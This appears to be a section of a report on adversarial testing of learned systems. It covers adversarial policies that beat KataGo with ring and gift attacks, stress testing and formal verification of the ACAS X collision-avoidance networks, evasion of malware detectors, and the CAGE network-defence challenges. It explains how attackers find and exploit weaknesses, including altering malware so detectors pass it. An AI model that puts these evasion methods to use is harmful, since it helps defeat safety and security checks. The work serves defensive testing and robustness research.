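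Here s is the current situation, a is the attacker's action and b is the victim's. The victim chooses b with probability π(b | s), and T is the probability that these two actions lead to situation s′. Because π never changes, P, the probability that the attacker's action leads from s to s′, doesn't change either. The attacker therefore has an ordinary one-player learning problem that standard methods can handle. The attacker needs to play many games but doesn't need to know the victim's weights.

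Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10 per cent. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer beat the normal blocker, and one retrained against both lost to the normal blocker about ten percentage points more often than before. New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as the old one had beaten the original. They did so by lying down and tripping the runners, which is closer to ordinary blocking. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that more retraining might eventually remove the attacks that rely on confusion.

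### An opponent for the strongest Go program

These robots were not very good at their sports, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

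KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move. A few dozen visits per move are enough to make KataGo stronger than any human.

The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not read its weights. Their adversary began with random weights and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A self-play program uses its own network for this, which would have been a mistake against a different program. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so the attackers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on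 to stronger versions and deeper search as it improved.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The adversary left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed as if the territory were safe. The adversary then passed too and won, because the scoring rules KataGo used gave it no points for territory that still contained the stray stones. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent of the effort used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

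### The ring of stones

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as any amateur would, but it plays elsewhere. It often estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until one move before the adversary captures the entire ring.

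Deeper search made KataGo lose less often, but it still lost most games. The adversary, which amateurs beat easily, won every game against KataGo without search, 97.3 per cent at 4,096 visits and 72 per cent at ten million. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be between 58 and 84 per cent. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not help, so it was probably not winning by looking further ahead.

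Training the opponent took 2,223 GPU-days, the equivalent of about three weeks on 100 data-centre GPUs. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. Based on a later estimate of KataGo's training, the share is 10 per cent.

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. People have used the attack with far more success. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games, then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat several leading programs. As far as Wang and colleagues know, KataGo's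 users had never exploited the weakness before, despite years of studying the program and playing against it.

### Three defences and their new opponents

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to close the gap. They argued that Go should be a favourable case because the attacker has few legal moves, the program is far better than people, and perfect play would be both strong and impossible to exploit. The table gives their main results. Its last column compares the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built on, with the computing used to train its target.

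| Program attacked | Adversary | Target's visits | Adversary's wins | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-built positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
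| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such positions | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
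| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Program with a transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Hand-built positions.** KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022. He started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

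The December 2023 version had received more than twice as much of this training, but Tseng and colleagues still beat it with another ring attack. They also found a new weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a direct signal about which moves the rule forbids.

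Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training positions in February 2024. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65 per cent to 3 per cent. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7 per cent of KataGo's training. The retrained adversary won 75 per cent of games with a larger, more oblong ring.

The second defence was iterated adversarial training. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the new KataGo. In each round of defence, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. It soon beat each adversary in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. The ninth adversary still won most of its games at 4,096 visits, using a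 ring around a very small group.

A defence trained against one line of attackers may work only against them, so Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. This adversary, too, learned a ring attack. After 500 GPU-days it won more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits, which took less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended KataGo. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent of games, whereas the original had won 97 per cent against the undefended version. The nine rounds of training had therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more deeply.

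Adversarial training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original undefended version won 66 per cent of its games against the hardened one. Image recognisers similarly lose accuracy through adversarial training, although nothing about Go itself requires a loss of skill.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and passes it on layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on a long ring. For the third defence, the researchers trained a new program with a transformer, in which any point can exchange information directly with any other. The program reached about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

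The original adversary, with no further training, still won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation for the weakness. The retraining took a lot of compute, roughly 400 GPU-days compared with 563 to train the transformer itself, and Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

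### Later defences and attacks

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help more. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two and tested the resulting network on 24 recorded games that Wang and colleagues had supplied. The probability of a successful attack fell from 70 to 24 per cent. But the adversary in a recorded game cannot adapt to the new network, and Wu's patched KataGo had also done well against old attacks.

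KataGo moved to a transformer in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new version plays much better and misreads complicated fights less often. But KataGo was already far stronger than the adversaries that beat it, so this improvement is only weak evidence that the ring attack no longer works.

Another problem with patching is that a defence that adds software to a robot gives the attacker something new to attack, whereas KataGo's defences mostly changed its weights. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote and revised attacks and defences for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid over eight rounds. In the humanoid's fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers attacked the new defence itself. There was only one run for each machine, so how often this would happen is unknown.

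### What self-play leaves out

In theory, self-play should produce a program that nobody can exploit. Idealised versions of it converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A program's exploitability is how much more often the best possible opponent wins against it than against perfect play. If two perfect players alternate colours, each wins half the games, so an adversary that wins 97 per cent shows that the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

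In practice, training improves a program on the positions it meets, and both sides in self-play tend to steer towards the same ones. If a ring decides only one self-play game in 100,000, and the program always misjudges it, the mistake occurs too rarely for training to correct it reliably. Neither side learns to form rings deliberately, because both use the same network and misjudge them in the same way. An adversary that can bring about a ring in almost every game can therefore exploit the mistake to win almost every time.

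This also helps to explain why the patches failed to generalise. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's own account of the work, Wu wrote that rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn them well, which leaves many separate flaws. Any one adversary probably finds and exploits only one or two of these, so training against it removes only those. A person would treat a ring around three stones and a ring around six as the same problem, but KataGo seems to have learned them as different problems. Tseng and colleagues found that its defences did not carry over smoothly from one to the other.

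The evidence against self-play is still circumstantial. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution and regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, but the cause could also be deep learning in general. In other games, more practice against opponents has made agents harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against successive versions of a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. These opponents won about one unit per round against an early version, and steadily less as self-play continued. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents trained with two players and found almost all of them harder to exploit than one trained alone. Self-play reduces exploitability, but much can remain even after a very long training run, as it did with KataGo.

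Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose more of these gaps but would take more computing. They also suggest finding faster ways to generate attacks, because the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much computing as the defences. Their third suggestion is to update the program while opponents are trying to exploit it. For a weapon, that would mean giving up the frozen model on which its approval depends.

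### What an enemy would need

Armed forces have reason to take these results seriously, since developers also use self-play to train air-combat agents and train attackers in simulated networks. But an enemy could hardly practise on the real machine for long enough without its owner noticing. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, which at ten decisions a second would mean 23 days of continuous combat with the same drone.

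A captured or copied model removes this obstacle, because the enemy can run it in simulation as often as he likes. Wang and colleagues had this advantage, since anyone can download KataGo. They also had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go fully define the game. An enemy would also have to simulate the drone's flight and sensors, and an attack that depends on small details might fail in real flight.

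An enemy without a copy of the system could try to build one. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes an attack that learns to imitate its opponent while training an adversary against it. Recordings of past battles might serve a similar purpose, though they would cover only situations that had already arisen. The enemy could also train his own agent by similar methods and look for weaknesses the two systems share. The automatic attack transferred poorly between Go programs, but people who understood the ring attack could use it against programs they had never studied. Similarly, even if the weights are kept secret, a pilot who learns that a certain manoeuvre confuses one drone could try it on another and tell his colleagues if it works.

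A failed attack has worse consequences for an enemy in battle than in Go. The adversaries that beat KataGo lose to amateurs, and attacks on an early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later ones, so an enemy who has prepared for the wrong version of a drone may lose the fight. But in the nine-round series, the newer adversaries generally beat all the older versions of KataGo, which is less reassuring for an armed force that updates its machines slowly.

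Onboard computing power also matters, because the newly trained adversary in that series usually won only when KataGo's search was short. A Go program can take longer over a move, but a small drone has limited power and perhaps a fraction of a second to decide. Testers should therefore limit the agent under attack to the computing power and time it will have in service, rather than the greater amounts available in a laboratory.

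The defender can train adversaries before the enemy does, using the real model and usually a better simulator. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the minimum computing power an attacker needs to reach a given win rate. A test can only set an upper limit on that minimum, because a better method might need less, but the result is still useful to a buyer if the adversaries were trained against the version being sold.

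## Searching a simulator for likely failures: the ACAS X collision-avoidance system

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches a simulator for the most likely failures, and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Designers want to know which failures are most likely because two aircraft can nearly always collide if one pilot swerves at the other late enough. Tests for ordinary flight therefore have to be more selective than the attacks on KataGo, which could use any legal move, however strange.

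### What ACAS X does

Large airliners and cargo aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system. For decades this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as a replacement because TCAS would give too many needless alerts as air traffic grew. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

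The designers of ACAS X described encounters as a decision problem with uncertain information and had a computer work out the best advice. The version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. The table listing its advice for each situation took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained small neural networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes.

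The usual measure of safety is the rate of near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In about six million simulated encounters, the rate was 2.18 per 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 with ACAS X, according to official figures that Lee and colleagues quote. In another set of encounters, ACAS X gave about half as many alerts as TCAS.

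### Why random simulation rarely reaches a failure

Near collisions occur in 1.74 of every 10,000 randomly simulated encounters, or about one in 5,700. Six million runs yield about a thousand, which is enough to estimate the rate. But nearly all the computing goes to encounters that end safely, and a designer who wants to know how one particular encounter could go wrong may need many more runs.

Failures are hard to find by random simulation because they usually require several events in the right order. Suppose a near collision requires five particular manoeuvres, each at a particular moment, and each has a one in ten chance of happening at that moment. Random simulation would produce all five about once in 100,000 runs. If each correct manoeuvre brought the aircraft noticeably closer together, a tester who kept what worked and varied the rest could find all five in about 50 runs.

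### How adaptive stress testing works

In adaptive stress testing, a search program chooses what the simulated pilots, wind and sensors do next, and learns from the results. An ordinary simulation leaves these events to chance. The program could control sensor noise or the pilots' reaction times, but in the ACAS X experiments it controlled only how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The sensors were perfect, and every pilot obeyed the system exactly, five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after any later one.

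The program receives a reward R at each step of the encounter:

- before the end, R = log p(x | s)
- at the end, if there was a near collision, R = R_E
- at the end, if there was none, R = −d

Here x is the chosen disturbance, s is the current situation, and p is the probability of x in that situation, according to a model of normal flying. d is the smallest distance between the aircraft during the encounter, so a narrow miss scores better than a wide one. R_E is a fixed bonus, generally zero according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). Adding the logarithms of the step probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so among paths that end in a near collision, the most probable has the highest total.

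The table shows two invented paths, each with two manoeuvres and a near collision at the end.

| Path | First probability | Second probability | Both together | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fairly sharp turns | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | −2.3 − 3.0 = −5.3 |
| Ordinary flight, then a violent dive | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | −0.1 − 9.2 = −9.3 |

The program ranks the two turns above the dive because they are about 56 times as likely. An uneventful path on which the aircraft miss each other by 400 feet would score about −400, so it would rank below either near collision.

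The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not read or save. Lee and colleagues therefore controlled the simulator's random seeds, the numbers from which it generates its apparently random choices. Repeating the same seeds reproduces the same flight, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the encounter. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in Go programs:

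1. From the start of the encounter, the program follows seeds that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for seeds it has seldom tried.
2. At some points it adds a new seed, more often at points it has visited many times.
3. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it lets the simulator finish the encounter at random.
4. It adds up the rewards, updates the average for each seed on the path and keeps a record of the best path so far.

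The bonus is c × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the program has tried the seed there, and c is a constant, set to 100. After 100 visits, a seed tried once gets a bonus of 215, and one tried 25 times gets 43. The bonus keeps the program from settling on the first path that looks promising.

### What the search found

Lee and colleagues took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of American radar data and ran 2,000 simulations from each. The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, random simulation found none. In the other 82 encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

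In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb was already below the other aircraft when starting to climb. Other failures combined fast turns with steep descents. Some pilots manoeuvred against the advice before obeying it, though ACAS X coped with most such cases. In other failures, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards one that was about to pass safely. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier to guard against such moves, but then every pilot would get more alerts.

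With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The aircraft all started on a circle and flew towards its centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds, so this proportion is a poor guide to the risk in normal traffic. One failure exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages so that one aircraft goes up and the other down, but with three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. In this encounter, all three then received the same instruction and converged without gaining any vertical separation. Finding this problem shows that the search can find real faults, although the developers already knew of this one.

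Each failure has a probability density, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings. The density is useful for ranking paths from the same starting position. It isn't the chance of an accident, partly because it leaves out how likely the aircraft were to start in that position.

A second version of the method compares two systems by running two simulators on the same seeds and rewarding a near collision that happens in one but not the other. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. They found 28 near collisions, from 10 starting positions, that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search found 39, from 22 positions. The number of positions is probably the better comparison, because paths from the same start may be nearly identical. ACAS X failed partly because it alerts less often. It waits longer before giving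 advice, which leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

The team reported its findings to the ACAS X developers, and the results contributed to the case for certification. The large random simulations measured how often near collisions still happened, and the team's results showed the developers how they might happen.

### Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove, rather than test in simulation, that 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks always gave acceptable advice in specified situations. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the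 left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is the one recommended.

Each network has about 13,000 parameters and six hidden layers, with 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) in total. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into zero (off). If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to a linear formula that the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, could check quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on–off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

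Reluplex avoids trying every combination of "on" and "off" units. It temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and considers "on" and "off" as separate cases only for units it has had to repair five times. It also works out the range of values each unit can receive. For example, a unit that computes max(0, x − 2) is always off if x lies between 0 and 1, so Reluplex can skip the "on" case. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units into cases, these ranges often showed whether each of the others was on or off.

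For each property, Reluplex looks for an input that violates it. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it rules out every case, the property holds for all inputs in the stated region, including inputs that were never simulated.

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 |
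| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
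| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| Distant intruder, in a narrower range of positions and speeds: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, refuted 36 and failed to finish 5. The 35 refutations in the second row were harmless. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers judged acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The other refutation was a real error, in which a network's advice differed from that of the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network, after which they would need a new proof.

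Katz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples around five chosen inputs to one network. They found some near two inputs and proved that there were none near the other three, even at the largest change they tested. For one input, allowing changes ten times larger increased the time for a proof from six seconds to four hours. Unlike randomised smoothing, Reluplex does not rely on a sample of noisy copies, but it rounds numbers as it calculates. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error and acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

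### How far verification has scaled

ACAS Xu is still a standard test for verification tools. In 2026 an annual competition set 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks and allowed 116 seconds for each. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

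A buyer should not expect a tool to solve 94 per cent of the problems for a new network, because the entrants vote on which problems the competition includes. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, had only 18 problems, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. The two image classifiers built purely as transformers had only about 70,000 parameters each and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For these two, the tools had to check changes of at most 1/255 per value, an eighth of the usual limit.

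Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One such CIFAR-10 model classified 57 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly and was provably right on 35 per cent at the 8/255 limit. The leading model hardened by adversarial training is far more accurate both on ordinary pictures and under attack, though its accuracy under attack has been measured rather than proved. Verification tools can still fail on networks trained for verification. On one of them, α,β-CROWN could not settle 14 per cent of 10,000 checks at a limit of 2/255, even with 1,000 seconds per check.

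Eight of the thirteen tools also gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. One did so 955 times, and the winner did so once. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but a claimed proof is harder to check, so the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked independently. Rounding can also make a network give slightly different outputs on different computers, so a result very close to a limit on the verifier's machine may not hold on the aircraft's.

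### Inaccurate simulators, missing properties and hostile pilots

The ACAS X simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. An expert reviewing the failures can spot such an error, but would find it harder to notice a failure that the simulator cannot produce. Lee and colleagues name sensor noise as one reason that near collisions cannot be eliminated, but they simulated sensors without noise, so the search could not find failures that depend on it.

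Recent work on drones tries to tie simulations more closely to real flights. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that reproduces a real flight test in simulation and then generates harder variants of it. *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025) recommends moving from simulation to tests with real hardware and then to field trials. If the field results are inconsistent, engineers may need to go back and test individual components. A simulator that accurately reproduces a calm flight may still be wrong about the harder variants, which stress tests rely on.

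Testers can also miss failures by leaving part of the system out of the simulation. In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026), a machine-learning model learns to add wind, obstacles and network disruption to a simulated traffic-management system for civil drones when the system is most vulnerable. The study excludes the software aboard each drone, so it cannot show how a fault in that software would affect the rest of the traffic.

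Proof does not require a simulator, but someone has to think of the right properties. The third property in the table is narrower than it sounds, covering only intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast and almost directly towards each other. Each property also concerns a single advisory, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with proofs about the aircraft's motion to account for this.

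Another problem for military use is that the probabilities in adaptive stress testing describe pilots who are not trying to cause a collision. An enemy can make an improbable manoeuvre on purpose. In the two-path example, he might choose the violent dive because it needs only one well-timed move, even though the search would have ranked it second. Lee and colleagues could reasonably treat sudden aggressive manoeuvres as extremely unlikely among airliners, but a hostile drone might make one in every encounter.

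A military tester could keep the probability term for wind and sensor noise but drop it for the enemy's manoeuvres, limiting them only by what the enemy's aircraft can physically do. The search for those manoeuvres would then resemble the training of KataGo's adversaries. A proof needs no such adjustment, because it covers every input in its region, whether chance or an enemy produces it. But neither a proof about the network nor a search that simulates perfect sensors covers an enemy who falsifies the sensor readings. The network may then give the advice that the proof guarantees for the intruder's reported position, while the intruder is somewhere else.

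## Learned cyber defenders: malware detectors and the CAGE network-defence challenges

Unlike the designers of ACAS X, who could assume that pilots want to avoid each other, designers of cyber defences have to assume an opponent from the start. They use learned models as malware detectors and network defenders. Malware detectors classify files as harmful or harmless and are in everyday use. Network defenders select responses to an intruder and so far run mostly in simulators.

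### Altering a program without breaking it

A malware detector classifies a program using a list of numbers called features, which other software extracts from the program. These might record the permissions an app requests or the system functions it calls. An attacker who knows the detector can calculate which features to change, much as an attacker can calculate which pixels to change in an image. Changed pixel values already form an image, so that attack is nearly complete, but there is usually no way to turn a changed list of features back into a program.

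Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define what the attacker has to do instead. If z is the program, T a series of alterations and φ the conversion into features, the attacker needs a T for which the detector accepts φ(T(z)) as harmless. The altered program T(z) must also meet four conditions:

- The attacker can produce it with the alterations available. Adding code is often possible where removing code would break something.
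- It still does its harmful work. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers put both versions through the same automated tests.
- It looks plausible to an analyst who inspects it.
- It survives ordinary clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

None of these conditions resembles the 8/255 limit on pixels. Pierazzi and colleagues consider the size of the change less relevant for software. Side effects restrict the attacker more. Suppose a detector adds up scores for a program's features, and the attacker wants to add a feature that lowers the total by 0.5. The code that supplies it may bring other features that raise the total by 0.2, so the total falls by only 0.3.

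Several earlier attacks did not meet these conditions. One added unused permissions, which a simple check would remove, and another may have changed what the apps did. Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that met all four conditions and tried it on a collection of 170,000 Android apps. It evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. The conditions make an attack harder to design, but once it is designed, a computer can repeat it thousands of times.

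Attackers have an easier task with malware than with RAND's Jeep in one respect, because a file arrives exactly as its maker left it. They can also test the file before releasing it. *Trident: Improving Malware Detection with LLMs and Behavioral Features* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no detector flags them.

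### Hardening a detector that has to keep up

Malware detectors get worse over time because new malware differs from the malware they were trained on. The usual remedy is to retrain them periodically on a selection of new files labelled by experts. Any hardening therefore has to remain effective after each retraining.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested this on a Windows detector that regularly adjusts itself so that older, labelled malware and newer, mostly unlabelled malware look alike to it. The study compared nine defences over five monthly updates. Without hardening, a PGD attack succeeded 28.6 per cent of the time. The best adversarial training cut this to 3.2 per cent, but only when it included attacks on both older and newer files.

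Protection against PGD did not carry over to MalGuise, a black-box attack, or vice versa, so the 3.2 per cent figure applies only to PGD. One possible reason protection did not carry over is that PGD directly changes the numbers in a program's list of features, so the detector may learn to resist lists that no working program could have. Defences trained on MalGuise did worse when their training included attacks on the older files.

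The study made its measurements at three false-alarm rates. This is necessary because a detector can appear robust simply by calling more files malicious. If a company checks a million harmless files a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent gives its analysts 1,000 files to investigate, and a rate of 1 per cent gives them 10,000. Hardening that works only at the higher rate may be useless to the company. A buyer should therefore choose a false-alarm rate its analysts can handle and compare attack success before and after hardening at that rate.

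### The network in CAGE 4

After a detector raises an alert, someone must still decide whether to isolate the computer, clean it or leave it alone. The CAGE challenges are public contests for programs that make such decisions. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research, has run them since 2021. The programs defend a network in CybORG, an open-source simulator that *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes as an environment for training both single agents and teams.

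TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* sets the fourth challenge, held in 2024, at a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Five agents share the defence of seven network zones and can send each other only very short messages. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user computers, and the numbers change every episode. The intruder starts in a contractor's undefended network and always keeps a foothold there.

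The defenders see alerts, not the intruder. Simulated users do ordinary work, and about 1 per cent of their actions look malicious. With some 70 defended computers on average, that could mean as many as 350 false alerts in an episode of 500 steps. Users also let the intruder in now and then by opening a phishing email. The defenders have these main actions:

| Action | Steps it takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
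| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malicious files on one computer |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a false service that only an intruder would use |
| Remove | 3 | Stops processes that alerts have marked as malicious |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a computer to a known good state |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens the connection to another zone |

A team starts at zero and can only lose points. It loses them when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the intruder disrupts a computer. Most penalties are between 1 and 5 points, but the penalty for a failed piece of work in an operational zone is 10 while that zone's mission is under way. A team that mistakenly restored a healthy computer there then could lose 50 points, if the computer's user tried to work during all five steps of the restoration.

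The scripted attacker picks an action at random at each step, with fixed probabilities that depend on whether it has found a computer, scanned it, gained a user's access or taken full control. The score is the total number of points in an episode, averaged over 100 episodes. A dummy agent supplied with the software lost 18,386 points per episode in the sample output that TTCP (2024) published.

### Rules written by hand took the first four places

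Learned defenders won the first two CAGE challenges. According to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, both used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, with one policy directing others. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the first winner had one policy trained against each of two scripted attackers, and a third trained to recognise the attacker and hand over to the matching policy. The judges then tested it against those same two attackers and a third that did nothing. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it lost 8.09 points on average in the hardest test, where a single compromised operational server loses the defender 10 points at every step. That is an excellent result, but it is little evidence of how the defender would perform against an attacker it had not practised against.

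KEEP, the best learned defender in the fourth CAGE challenge, came fifth. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes KEEP and calls it the highest-placed entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. KEEP treats the network as a graph of connected computers, so it can cope with networks of different sizes. The organisers thought most other learned entries failed because they could not adapt to networks that changed with each episode.

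The rules that beat KEEP were simple. PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* describes the third- and fourth-placed entries, which analysed each computer in turn and restored it if it held suspicious files. They scored −142.72 and −167.25, against −193.68 for KEEP. The same company's learned agent scored −1,113.1. A later learned defender, H-MARL Expert, scores about −130, but it uses expert-written rules to choose between its learned skills.

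### What a score measures

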